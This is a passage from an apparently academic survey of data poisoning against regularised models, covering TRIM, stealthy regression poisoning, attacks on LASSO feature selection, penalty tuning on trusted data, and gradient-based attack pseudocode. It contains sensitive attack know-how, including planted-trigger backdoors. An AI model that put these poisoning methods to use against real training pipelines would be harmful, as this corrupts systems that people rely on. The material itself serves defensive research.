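Christmann and Steinwart, whose theory underlies the Berkeley group's narrower 2010 claim, study learners that use a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Using a kernel amounts to replacing each input x with a feature vector Φ(x) of length √k(x, x) and fitting a linear model to these vectors. With the popular Gaussian kernel, every Φ(x) has length 1, however large x is, whereas with a linear kernel Φ(x) is x, so its length has no limit.

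Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, derived the influence function for this family of learners. The only part of it that depends on the planted point (x, y) is

$$-\,L'(y, f(x))\; S^{-1}\Phi(x)$$

where f is the function learned from clean data, L′ is the slope of the loss in the prediction, and S is the curvature of the whole objective, penalty included. Each of the three factors needs its own limit. A bounded kernel limits Φ(x), which deals with leverage points. The penalty limits S⁻¹, because it adds curvature in every direction. A loss with bounded slope limits L′, which deals with absurd labels. With a Gaussian kernel and a penalty in place, and no restriction on the labels, they found that influence is bounded exactly when the loss has bounded slope. The logistic loss for regression passes and squared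 error fails.

In the example above, absolute error with λ = 0.1 met two of the three conditions, but not the one on the kernel. These results are consistent with a breakdown point of 1/n for absolute error because the breakdown theorems cover linear models with inputs of any size, which also fail the kernel condition.

Poisoning is easier to limit in classification, where a label can only be 1 or −1. With a bounded kernel and a penalty, the learned score is bounded too, so even squared error cannot have an arbitrarily steep slope at any planted point. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) covers classification with support vector machines, kernel logistic regression, least squares and the loss behind AdaBoost. The 2007 theorem needs a smooth loss, but Christmann and Van Messem extended the approach in 2008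 to losses with kinks.

The limit on S⁻¹ is proportional to 1/λ, so a learner that satisfies all three conditions can still change a lot if λ is small, even though the change is bounded. Christmann and Steinwart give related limits for the effect of a single real data point.

### Poisoning regression, and trimming the poison

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression. They attacked ordinary least squares, ridge regression, the LASSO and the elastic net on three datasets covering health care, loans and house prices. All features and labels, including the attacker's, had to lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker could not cause infinite damage.

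Their main attack uses gradient ascent to solve the two nested problems from the first section. It changes both the features and the label of each poisoned point, whereas earlier attacks on classifiers changed only the features. A second attack takes less computation and needs little knowledge of the training process. It draws points that resemble the training data, rounds their features to 0 or 1, and gives each point whichever extreme label is further from the model's prediction.

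In the main result, the attack raised the mean squared error to 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. In a case study on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, it changed the predicted dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%, and for a tenth of these patients by 359%. So penalised regression can fail badly within an ordinary range of values.

TRIM is a defence similar to sparse least trimmed squares. The developer estimates how many training points are unpoisoned. TRIM then fits the regularised model to a random subset of that size, replaces the subset with the same number of points that have the smallest errors, and repeats until the subset stops changing. This brought the error to within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. In the comparisons most favourable to TRIM, its error was 1,295 times lower than that of regression with the Huber loss and 75 times lower than that of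 RANSAC, a method that fits many small random samples and keeps the fit that most points agree with.

The Huber loss is squared error with the slope capped for large errors. It performed poorly despite the theory above, probably because the labels lie between 0 and 1, so no planted label can be very far off. The cap would then have little effect, and the harm would come from the number of poisoned points.

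*Class 11*, a set of university seminar notes by Team Gibbon, summarises a guarantee for TRIM. Suppose there is one poisoned point for every five honest ones. TRIM keeps as many points as there are honest ones, so at most a fifth of those it keeps are poisoned. If it finds the best subset, the loss on that subset is no higher than the clean model's loss on the clean data, since TRIM could have chosen the clean data. The average loss over the honest points it kept is then at most 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times the clean model's. The guarantee doesn't cover honest points that TRIM threw away, and an attacker can exploit this by making honest points look worse than poisoned ones.

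In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues published *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, which gave the attacker a second objective besides damage, avoiding detection. They drew two lines parallel to the clean regression line, one standard deviation of the clean data's errors above and below it, and rewarded the attacker for keeping points close to these lines. A setting between 0 and 1 balances the two objectives, with 1 meaning damage only. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not which defence the developer would use.

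The attacks targeted ridge regression models trained on four datasets: loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The defences were TRIM, the Huber loss and SEVER, which discards points whose gradients are outliers. When the attacker cared mostly about stealth, most of the defences made the model worse than having no defence. Even when the attacker cared only about damage, some defences helped only at low poison fractions, for example below 15%, and made the model worse above that.

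When enough points are poisoned, the fitted line shifts towards them. Clean points then have the larger errors, so a method that drops the worst-fitting points drops clean ones. TRIM is one such method. In a small synthetic example, it began to keep poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the data, even though Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had given it the exact number of poisoned points.

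Stealthy points harmed an undefended model less than blatant ones did, so an attacker needs more of them. Squared error is dangerous because a point's pull on the model grows without limit as its error grows, but a stealthy point lies near the honest data, so its error and its pull are small. A penalty and a trimming step might therefore complement each other, with trimming forcing the attacker to use small pulls and the penalty limiting their combined effect. The 2026 experiments compared ways of filtering the data, not penalty strengths, so they don't test this. At a poison fraction of 20% or 30%, the penalty would in any case have to be strong enough to hurt accuracy.

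Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian version of ridge regression that learns both the penalty strength and the noise level from the data. It then rejects points outside an interval around the prediction. Poison that disagrees with the honest data raises the estimated noise and widens the interval, so BayesClean tends to keep honest points that TRIM would discard. It did better than most of the other defences when the poison fraction exceeded 20–30%, and it doesn't need an estimate of that fraction. DUTI, an older method that relies on a small trusted set, also did well except on the Boston data.

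### Attacks on the choice of features

An L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so developers also use it to choose which features a model uses. A security product may start with thousands of candidate features and keep a few dozen. An attacker can therefore also target the list of selected features.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, tested this on malware hidden in PDF files. They collected 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files and described each one by how often it contained each of 114 keywords from the PDF format. They capped counts at 20, since an attacker could otherwise influence the training without limit by stuffing a file with keywords. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and averaged the results over five random draws. The learners were the LASSO, ridge regression and an elastic net with equal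 parts of L1 and L2, all with squared error. For ridge regression, which sets no weight to zero, they ranked the features by the size of their weights.

The attack used gradients to choose poisoned files that would maximise the learner's own objective on clean data. At a poison fraction of 20%, or 75 planted files, the LASSO's classification error rose from 2% to about 20%. The elastic net and ridge regression did slightly better. Copying random files and flipping their labels did far less harm. An attacker who had to build the poison from a separate sample of 300 files did about as well as one who knew the real training set.

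Feature selection degraded at much lower levels of poisoning than the error rate did. Xiao and colleagues compared the top k features before and after the attack using an index that is 1 when the two lists agree and 0 when they overlap only as much as random lists would. For the top 30 of 114 keywords, a score of 0 means about eight in common. With less than 5% poison, around 15 files, the LASSO's score was close to zero. The elastic net's score also fell quickly, while ridge regression held up better. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge regression spreads weight over many features, so each training point has less effect on the ranking.

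This experiment is often cited as evidence that sparse penalties are dangerous. The evidence is fairly strong for feature selection, but the three penalties differed much less in classification error. All three learners used squared error, so the experiment did not test an L1 penalty with a hinge or logistic loss. Later researchers also objected that λ stayed fixed as the poison increased. Both the labels and the keyword counts were bounded, so the unlimited slope of squared error does not explain the result, and the L1 penalty has a weakness of its own.

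### Why the L1 penalty picks one twin

Suppose two features always agree in the honest data, like two PDF keywords that only occur together. Each of the 99 honest points has x₁ = x₂ = y, where y is the label and is either 1 or −1. These points determine the sum of the two weights but not how it is split between them. The L1 penalty doesn't determine the split either, since |0.9| + |0| equals |0.45| + |0.45|.

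One more data point determines the weights. Suppose its label is 1 and it contains only one of the two features, so its input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). With λ = 0.1 and half the average squared error as the loss, the weights (w₁, w₂) are as follows.

| Penalty | Extra point (1, 0) | Extra point (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (LASSO) | (0.90, 0) | (0, 0.90) |
| Half L1, half L2 (elastic net) | (0.51, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.51) |
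| L2 (ridge) | (0.50, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.50) |

Changing one point in a hundred makes the LASSO drop one feature and adopt the other. Neither version of the extra point is an outlier, and its label is reasonable. More data of the same kind would not help, because even with a million honest points, a single extra one would still determine which feature survives. The L2 penalty avoids the problem because splitting a weight equally between the two features halves the penalty (0.45² + 0.45² is half of 0.9²). In terms of the stability bound, L2, unlike L1, adds curvature in the direction in which the loss on the honest data is flat.

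Xu, Caramanis and Mannor turned this into a theorem: an algorithm that encourages sparsity, in the sense of not putting weight on redundant copies of a feature, cannot be uniformly stable. They included an early version in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), calling it a "no-free-lunch" theorem, and published a separate paper on it in 2011. The LASSO also has an equivalence with robust training, like the one for support vector machines. This is consistent with the theorem because such equivalences concern the worst-case training loss, and the loss on honest points is the same whichever copy the LASSO keeps.

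The example also suggests why the feature lists in the PDF experiment collapsed well before the error rate did. On a file that contains both keywords, both versions of the LASSO give the same score. The poisoning does harm later, if a malware writer can remove the one keyword the detector still uses and leave the other in place. Xiao and colleagues describe such an integrity attack, in which poison steers the learner towards features that are easy to fake, but they did not test it.

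The elastic net's L2 term gives it the curvature that the LASSO lacks, and its weights barely change in the table, yet its feature list in the PDF experiment became almost as random as the LASSO's. Stable weights do not guarantee a stable ranking. If many features have weights of similar size, or weights close to the cut-off, small changes are enough to reshuffle the list.

### Steering the selection, with and without the data

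Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, studied an attacker who wants LASSO to select or exclude particular features. The attacker sees the whole dataset and alters existing values within a budget, but does not insert new points. This attack is harder to compute than one on ridge regression because the L1 penalty has a kink at zero, where its gradient is undefined. Li, Lai and Cui replaced the kink with a smooth barrier, used the resulting gradients to compute the attack, and gradually tightened the approximation.

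In one of their tests, the LASSO predicts the octane rating of petrol from its light spectrum, with 60 samples and 401 wavelengths. Neighbouring wavelengths are very highly correlated. The attack suppressed two of the wavelengths that the LASSO had used, brought in two that it had not used, and left two others nearly unchanged. The share of variation explained on test data (R²) fell from 0.979 to 0.694. The test set held only 12 samples, so the second figure is rough, but the attack clearly controlled individual features.

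*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) examines how much an attack on LASSO depends on seeing the training data. It compares two attackers who insert the same number of points. Both know the algorithm and the data distribution, but only one sees the training set. The attacker wins if the list of selected features changes.

If the LASSO objective is written as the summed squared error plus 2λ times the sum of absolute weights, a feature stays out of the model as long as its correlation with the remaining errors, Σxᵢr, lies between −λ and λ. The attack adds k identical rows in which the chosen feature is 1, all other features are 0 and the label is 1. Each row raises that feature's correlation by 1 and doesn't change the others, so the feature enters the model once its original correlation plus k exceeds λ.

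Here the penalty clearly protects the model, since the attacker must add one more row for every unit of λ, but the protection can be small. For a lung cancer dataset with 187 smokers and 19,993 genes, λ was set to 9.35 so that the LASSO would select a reasonable number of genes. By the rule above, an attacker could then make the LASSO select any gene it had left out by planting ten patients, provided their label has the right sign. After the usual rescaling, the planted patients each look like an average patient with one gene slightly raised, so an outlier filter would have little to detect them by.

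An attacker can plant fewer rows by finding an irrelevant feature that is already close to the threshold by chance. Any given irrelevant feature is unlikely to be that close, but among hundreds of thousands there will probably be one. An attacker with the data can search for it, while an attacker without the data has to guess. Deng and colleagues used this to prove that, for any number of planted points and any two success rates, there is a problem in which the informed attacker succeeds at least as often as the higher rate and no uninformed attacker succeeds more often than the lower one. The LASSO finds the right features in these problems when nobody interferes.

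In the paper's experiments on real gene data, even an attacker who had seen half of the training set could not pick out the most vulnerable feature. Partial knowledge helped much sooner on images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy. The paper concludes that keeping training data secret can be a real defence, and that it differs from hiding the algorithm because the secret is random, like a cryptographic key.

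The PDF experiment, however, suggests that secrecy helps little, because a substitute sample worked about as well as the real one. That attacker had only 114 features and wanted to raise the overall error, which depends on broad patterns that any sample will show. Secrecy should help most when features far outnumber training points and the attacker is looking for a chance pattern in one particular dataset.

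## Choosing the penalty strength when the data may be poisoned

In the PDF experiment, Xiao and colleagues kept λ the same however many files they poisoned. A developer who noticed the error rising would probably have increased λ. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues argued that a fixed λ makes regularisation look weaker than it is. Their defender has a small set of examples known to be clean and chooses λ afresh for each level of poisoning, against an attacker who anticipates the choice. They extended the work in a larger study in 2023.

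### Why the usual methods fail

Developers often tune λ by cross-validation. They split the training data into, say, five parts, train on four, measure the error on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. They do this for a range of values of λ and keep the one with the lowest average error.

Tuning λ on clean data tends to favour a weak penalty. In 2021 Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that strengths above about 2.7 brought no benefit on clean data. When they tuned under attack, they allowed strengths of up to 200, 400 or 20,000, depending on the dataset. A developer who tunes λ before the data is poisoned and never retunes it may therefore have far too weak a penalty.

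Repeating cross-validation on the poisoned data can still select too weak a penalty, because the held-out part contains poison too. The attacker's points resemble one another, so a weakly penalised model that has trained on four fifths of them predicts the rest well. Suppose 10% of the data are poisoned. With a weak penalty, the model gets 8% of honest points wrong and disagrees with the labels of 20% of the poisoned points. With a strong penalty, these figures are 4% and 95%. Cross-validation gives the weak penalty an error of 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 20% = 9.2% and the strong one 13.1%, so the developer picks the weak penalty, even though it produces twice as many mistakes on honest points.

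A third option is to fix λ at a very high value. This shrinks all the weights towards zero, but a classifier can still predict the class from the sign of a tiny score. With two classes of equal size, logistic regression under a very strong penalty approximately assigns each input to the class whose average it resembles more. A few planted points can't move an average far if their features are bounded. But this rule ignores how features vary together, so on many problems it makes more mistakes than a properly fitted model even without an attack.

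### Tuning on trusted examples

A trusted validation set is a small set of examples known to be clean. The defender still trains on the large, possibly poisoned dataset, but picks the λ that gives the lowest loss on the trusted examples.

The single-weight ridge regression from the previous section shows what this can and can't repair. Its training data has 99 honest points with x equal to 1 or −1 and y = x, and the attacker may choose the hundredth. The trusted examples also follow y = x.

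| Hundredth point | Slope with no penalty | λ chosen on trusted examples | Resulting slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (10, 50) | 3.0 | 4 | 1 |
| (10, −10) | 0.0 | As large as allowed | 0 |
| (1, −1000) | −9.0 | As large as allowed | 0 |

The point (10, 50) makes the line too steep, and a λ of 4 exactly undoes the damage. The point (1, −1000) instead gives the slope the wrong sign, and the penalty can shrink a slope but not reverse it, so the defender can do no better than flatten the line. This cuts the mean squared error on honest data from 100 to 1, compared with zero for the clean model. An attacker who knows that the defender will tune λ has no reason to use such an extreme label, since the much milder point (10, −10) does the same final harm.

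If the penalty covers every weight and λ has no upper limit, the defender can always choose a λ large enough to push the weights close to zero. A well-tuned model's loss on the trusted set is therefore never worse than that of a model that outputs zero for everything. A fixed λ gives no such limit on the loss with squared error. The limit is too weak to guarantee a useful model, and how far a tuned λ improves on it depends on the data and the attack, so it has to be measured by experiment.

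### The two-sided problem

The attack from the first section had the attacker choose poisoned points D_p to maximise the trained model's loss on clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues added the defender's choice of λ:

$$\min_{\lambda} \; \max_{D_p} \; L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* = \arg\min_{w} \Big\{ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c \cup D_p} \ell(f_w(x), y) + \lambda J(w) \Big\}$$

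D_val is now the defender's trusted set. The attacker knows the training data, the model, the loss and D_val, but can't alter D_val. Both sides account for retraining, because any change to the poison or to λ changes w*, and they care only about the resulting model.

In the formula, the defender chooses λ first, and the attacker then finds the worst points for that λ. In practice the attacker usually moves first, and the defender tunes λ on data that already contain the poison. Moving second can only help the defender, so an exact solution of the formula would, if anything, overestimate the trusted loss. But nobody can compute an exact solution for problems of realistic size.

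### Passing gradients back through training

To improve a poisoned image, the attacker needs to know how a small change in each pixel would alter the final model's trusted loss, and the defender needs to know the same about λ. Changing one number at a time and retraining would take too many training runs, because the attacks in the 2023 study adjust 274,400 pixel values at once for the smaller images and over a million for the larger ones.

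Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead used reverse-mode differentiation, which treats the whole training run as one long formula. Training by gradient descent is a sequence of T steps, each depending on the previous weights, the poisoned inputs and λ. The method records the weights at every step, then retraces the run from the end, computing how much each step contributed to the final loss. In the sketch below, X holds the features of the poisoned points, G is the gradient of the penalised training loss with respect to the weights, and η and α are step sizes. The procedure adjusts s, the logarithm of λ, so that λ stays positive.

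```
copy m training points, flip their labels, call their features X
set s to a starting value

repeat:
    w[0] = starting weights
    for t = 0 to T−1:                         (train)
        w[t+1] = w[t] − η · G(w[t], X, s)

    a = gradient of the trusted loss at w[T]
    gX = 0,  gs = 0
    for t = T−1 down to 0:                    (retrace)
        gX = gX − η · (dG/dX)ᵀ a
        gs = gs − η · (dG/ds)ᵀ a
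        a  = a  − η · (dG/dw) a

    X = X + α · gX, clipped to valid inputs   (attacker goes up)
    s = s − α · gs, clipped to allowed range  (defender goes down)
```

While the program retraces the run, the variable a records how the final trusted loss would change if the weights at the current step were slightly different. For an L2 penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², the term dG/ds is λw, the pull towards zero. If a stronger pull at that step would have lowered the trusted loss, the step contributes to raising λ. The poisoned features instead move in whichever direction raises the trusted loss.

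An older approach computes the effect of the poison from the trained model's second derivatives. It requires training to have converged, and its simplest form inverts a matrix with one row and one column per weight. For the largest network in the study, which has 198,785 weights, that matrix would have about 40 billion entries. Retracing 800 training steps instead requires storing about 160 million numbers. Retracing also works when training stops early, which matters because each update of X and λ requires another training run. If T is too small, the gradient is crude, but a large T can overfit the poison and λ to the trusted set.

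### One poisoned point and the best λ for it

This work is the source of the toy case in section 2, in which an L2 penalty kept a single poisoned point from moving the boundary far. The two classes are clouds centred six units apart, and there are 64 trusted points. The attacker copies a trusted point from one class, gives it the other class's label and moves it by gradient steps within a square 19 units wide.

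Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also mapped the best penalty strength for every position of the poisoned point. For each position, they trained models with strengths from about 0.0003 to 400 and kept the strength that gave the lowest error on the trusted points. The best strength was much larger where the poisoned point could seriously harm an unpenalised model than where it could do little harm. A defender therefore can't choose one λ in advance that is right for every position, even in two dimensions with a single poisoned point.

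### Experiments on images

The 2021 experiments used logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 0s from 8s (MNIST), T-shirts from pullovers (Fashion-MNIST), and dogs from fish (ImageNet, with features from a pretrained network). Each training set had 512 examples, of which the attacker replaced up to 85, or 16.6%. The defender had 171 trusted examples.

In 2023 Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used 5,000 training images per task and up to 1,750 poisoned ones, or 35%. The tasks were telling 0 from 8, trousers from pullovers, and aeroplanes from frogs, the last with images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They had 500 trusted images for the first two tasks and 1,000 for the third. They trained small neural networks with two hidden layers as well as logistic regression. Both studies averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

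The researchers optimised the poisoned images in batches of 350, freezing each batch before starting the next and learning λ from scratch each time. For comparison, they computed separate attacks against models with a fixed λ. The fixed values included one tuned by cross-validation on clean data and a large one, which gave a penalty strength of 1,000 in the 2023 logistic regression experiments, or 10,000 for CIFAR-10. The papers plot the test errors as curves and describe them in words, but don't give percentages. For logistic regression with an L2 penalty, the pattern is as follows.

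| Penalty | Test error with no attack | Test error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| None or very weak | Low | Rises sharply |
| Tuned on clean data | Low | Rises sharply |
| Large and fixed | Clearly higher, most of all on CIFAR-10 | Rises slightly in 2021, moderately in 2023 |
| Learned on the trusted set | About as low as with a weak penalty | Rises moderately, ending near the large fixed penalty |

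The second row matters most for ordinary practice. A developer who carefully tunes λ on clean data ends up about as exposed to poisoning as one who barely uses a penalty. The last row shows that an L2 penalty with a suitable λ makes the same model, on the same kind of data, much more resistant. In the 2021 experiments, its error stopped rising as the attacker added more points.

The trade-off between robustness and accuracy is clearest with the large fixed penalty, which keeps the model's error nearly constant as the amount of poison grows but makes it higher when there is none. Learning λ avoids this extra error when there is no attack. The trade-off remains under heavy poisoning, because the learned penalty is then strong too and the model can't fit the clean data as closely.

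*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) gives a more recent example, which penalises gradients instead of weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty made a planted trigger work less often but always reduced test accuracy. Training for 450 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 90 raised training accuracy but also made the trigger more effective, so the trade-off remained.

The 2023 results for neural networks followed the same pattern as those for logistic regression, but the penalty made a larger difference. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the network's flexibility, which gives an attacker more ways to bend the decision boundary. They did not test networks with a penalty tuned on clean data, because cross-validation would have taken too much computation. They compared the learned λ only with no penalty and a very strong one, so it is less clear how much it would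 improve on a sensibly tuned penalty.

### How the learned penalty behaves

The learned λ rose with the poison fraction and then levelled off. Without a penalty, poisoning made the weights grow, and the stronger penalty counteracted this up to a point. λ may have levelled off because a stronger penalty also reduces what the model learns from honest data, so beyond some strength the loss on trusted examples stops improving. In the single-weight example, this stage is reached immediately when the attacker reverses the slope.

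L1 and L2 penalties reduced the harm by similar amounts. The L1 penalty can switch between two equivalent features when one training point changes, but this can leave predictions on ordinary data unchanged, and the trusted set measures only prediction loss. Under either penalty, the lists of most important features drifted away from those learned from clean data as poison increased, though less than with no penalty. A large L2 penalty kept the lists steadier than a large L1 penalty did. The learned λ generally kept them steadier than no penalty but less steady than the large fixed one, as one would expect when λ is not chosen for feature stability. Someone who wants to interpret the features would have to tune λ for that purpose.

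In some of the neural network runs, each layer had its own λ. Under moderate attack, the penalties for the second hidden layer and the output layer rose faster than the one for the first layer. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the first layer's penalty began to rise faster at about 20% poison, and under the strongest attacks the regularisation was more even across layers. The researchers take this as a sign that later layers are more vulnerable. That's plausible, but separate penalties gave almost the same test error as a single shared one, so a developer seems to gain little from them.

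With a learned λ, a larger trusted set lowered test error on CIFAR-10 but raised it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A larger set can hurt because the attacker also sees it and uses it to design the poison. When there are only a few trusted examples, the poison can do great harm on those examples but less on new ones. In the runs without a penalty, where the defender didn't use the trusted set, enlarging it made the attack stronger on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If the defender can keep the trusted examples secret, this disadvantage presumably disappears and having more of them should help.

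### How near the attacks come to the worst case

The problem is strongly NP-hard, and these attacks, like the earlier one on support vector machines, are only local optima, so they may understate the worst case. The search can also miss a better λ, which makes the defence look weaker than it is. At high poison fractions, networks with a learned λ did slightly worse than those with the large fixed λ, even though the defender could have chosen that value. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this result to the search.

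A missed attack is harder to notice, because no one knows the true worst case. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found existing indiscriminate attacks relatively ineffective against modern architectures. They derived a threshold for the poison fraction below which such attacks have little effect. However, the attacks in the 2021 and 2023 experiments did large harm to unpenalised models.

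The stability bound is too loose to be useful here. With the study's step size of 0.1, gradient descent would diverge if a penalty strength of 1,000 applied to the average loss. The strength therefore presumably applies to the loss summed over 5,000 images, which is equivalent to 0.2 for the average loss. The attacker can set each of an image's 784 pixels anywhere between 0 and 1, so a poisoned input can have length 28. At 7% poison, the smallest amount tested, the bound allows a score to move by 2 × 28² × 0.07 / 0.2, or about 550, even though no score can exceed about 74. The penalty did protect the model in these experiments, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it would do so against a better attack.

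In their January 2026 study of regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues defend poison fractions such as 35% as realistic by pointing to sensors and other connected devices. Few suppliers make these devices, so many units share the same flaw, and an attacker who can compromise one can compromise the rest with little extra effort. This argument applies better to industrial data than to images collected from the web.

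### Targeted attacks leave no trace in the trusted loss

All the attacks described so far are meant to raise the overall error, which the trusted set measures. An attacker who wants one particular input misclassified, or who plants a trigger, tries to leave the model's other predictions unchanged. The loss on the trusted set is then much the same as it would be with clean training data, so a defender who minimises it will pick roughly the λ that suits clean data, however successful the attack. The 2023 paper leaves targeted attacks to future work, but this outcome is fairly predictable.

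The defender could add a safety margin by using a stronger penalty than the one that performs best on the trusted set, but it's hard to know how large the margin should be, or even whether it will help. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) analyses a planted trigger in a regression model and finds that the trigger's success does not always rise or fall steadily with λ. Clean trusted examples don't contain the trigger, so the defender can't use them to tell where the model lies on the curve of trigger success against λ.

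### Other uses for the same trusted examples

The 2021 and 2023 papers compare different ways of setting the penalty. For a defender who has trusted data, the simplest alternative to tuning λ is to discard the suspect data and train on the trusted examples alone. In the 2021 paper, the trusted set was a third the size of the training set. With classes as easy to separate as 0 and 8, a model trained on 171 clean images might well beat one trained on 512 images with heavy poisoning. Neither paper reports that comparison, though Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say they were only trying to show what a developer can gain from standard tools, not to build the best defence.

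Other methods use trusted examples to find the poison. DUTI, for example, looks for the training points that most influence the error on a trusted set. BayesClean instead learns its penalty strength from the poisoned training set, choosing the strength and noise level that make the observed data most probable. But BayesClean also rejects suspicious points, and the 2026 regression study doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, so it leaves open whether a λ learned without trusted data would protect a model by itself. All the defences in that study, including BayesClean, were less effective for neural networks than for linear models.

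Carnerero Cano's doctoral thesis, *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning* (2024), which grew out of this work, places the choice of λ between cleaning the data and training the model. A defender could filter out conspicuous poison and use a tuned penalty to reduce the effect of the rest, a combination the 2023 paper also lists as future work. The two defences may interfere, because Koh, Steinhardt and Liang found cases in which a stronger penalty made outlier detectors less effective.

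The effort needed to obtain trusted data depends on how carefully someone has to check them. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists defences that assume 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 verified clean images, so the 500 or 1,000 used for tuning λ are not unusual. It also cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had correct labels and slightly changed pixels, so a quick look by a person is not enough to make an example trusted. The paper's own method uses both clean examples and examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned, and flags training images that resemble the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test with targeted attacks that use no trigger, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. Tuning λ on clean examples offers little help against those attacks.

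Han and colleagues also report that several defences built on a clean reference set collapse when less than 1% of that set is poisoned. A single bad image among 100 made one detector perform worse than random guessing. Tuning λ ought to be less fragile, because the trusted examples determine only one number. If the defender compares strengths by error rate on 500 examples, one bad example can change each strength's error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, so it can't reverse the order of two strengths that differ by more than 0.4 points. Ten bad examples could reverse a gap of up to four points, which might be enough to make the defender choose the weak penalty again. The argument also fails if the defender compares average loss instead, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do, because one confidently misclassified example can then affect the average as much as many ordinary examples do.

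## Why a stronger penalty can raise the error

The stability bound limits how far poison can move the weights w. A linear classifier's mistakes depend only on the direction of w, because doubling or halving w doesn't change the sign of the score w·x. A stronger penalty makes w shorter, so the attacker can't move it as far, but a smaller shift is then enough to change its direction. On some data a strongly penalised model is therefore easier to poison than a weakly penalised one.

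### The limit of a very strong penalty

As the derivation of the stability bound noted, once λ reaches R² in a hinge-loss model with no intercept, no training point can get past the margin. Every point then keeps pulling on the weights, and the solution is the average of yx divided by λ:

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

With the logistic loss, each point contributes yx times a factor that approaches ½ as the scores shrink, so w ends up pointing in the same direction. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) gives both results and proves the second for a broad family of smooth convex losses. In this range, changing λ changes the size of the scores but not their signs.

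Whether poison reverses the model is then a matter of simple addition. Let a be the length of the average of yx over the honest points, and let r be the greatest length the attacker may give a planted point. The honest points contribute (1 − ε)a to the overall average. The attacker can contribute up to εr in the opposite direction, which is enough to reverse the model if

$$\varepsilon > \frac{a}{a + r}$$

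Suppose the clean average has length 0.3, inputs may be up to 10 long, and 3% of the data are poisoned. The clean data contribute 0.97 × 0.3 = 0.291, and the poison contributes 0.03 × 10 = 0.30 in the opposite direction. The sum therefore points the wrong way by 0.009, and the model gets every input wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Neither contribution depends on λ, so raising λ from 100 to 10,000 changes nothing.

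Random mistakes in the labels have a much milder effect. If each label is wrong with probability ρ, the average of yx is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, which shrinks it but keeps its direction as long as ρ is below one half. A strong L2 penalty therefore protects against careless labelling. Van Rooyen and colleagues tested this on a small artificial dataset designed to defeat ordinary losses. With 40% of the labels flipped, a support vector machine with almost no penalty had an average error rate of 42%, while the strong-penalty solution made no errors. They left outlying inputs, the kind an attacker would plant, to future work.

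### When a weaker penalty rescues the model

The calculation so far covers only very large λ. For smaller λ, suppose every honest input is (0.3, 0) if its label is 1 and (−0.3, 0) if its label is −1. An attacker who plants points at (−10, 0) with label 1 reverses a hinge-loss model at every λ, including zero, because no weights can fit both groups. If the planted points are at (−9.9, 1) instead, still with label 1 and still 3% of the data, a model can fit every point by putting enough weight on the second feature, and the outcome depends on λ.

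| λ | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Distance the poison moves the weights | Honest points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.8 | 29 | 29 | None |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 2.9 | 4.3 | None |
| 0.1 | −0.06 | 0.30 | 3.1 | All |
| 1 | −0.006 | 0.03 | 0.31 | All |

The weight on the first feature switches to the wrong sign at a λ of about 0.03. Without the poison, the model classifies every honest point correctly at all four penalty strengths, so ordinary underfitting isn't the cause. With a weak penalty, the model can put a weight of 29 on the second feature, which fits the planted points without affecting honest inputs, because their second feature is zero. A strong penalty prevents such a large weight, and the solution with the lowest combined loss and penalty then has the wrong sign on the first feature.

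In this example, the poison moves the weights furthest when λ is smallest, where it does no damage. As λ grows, the weights move less, as the stability bound predicts, but the clean model's scores also shrink, so a small shift in the weights is enough to change the sign of a score.

### Unpenalised intercepts

Many implementations add an intercept b to the score and leave it out of the penalty. A very strong penalty then shrinks w towards zero but not b, so b alone decides the predictions. With the hinge loss, once λ exceeds 2R², every input gets whichever label is more common in the training data. If the two classes are equal in size, a single extra point can decide which label every input gets.

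The logistic loss is less abrupt. If poison labelled 1 makes up 3% of a dataset whose clean examples are evenly split between the two classes, 51.5% of all the labels are 1 and the intercept settles near ln(0.515/0.485), or 0.06. When λ is large enough to keep |w·x| below 0.06 for every input, the model always predicts 1 and misclassifies half of the clean inputs. A developer can avoid this by penalising the intercept as well, or by using trusted examples to set the threshold between the classes.

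### The Enron experiment

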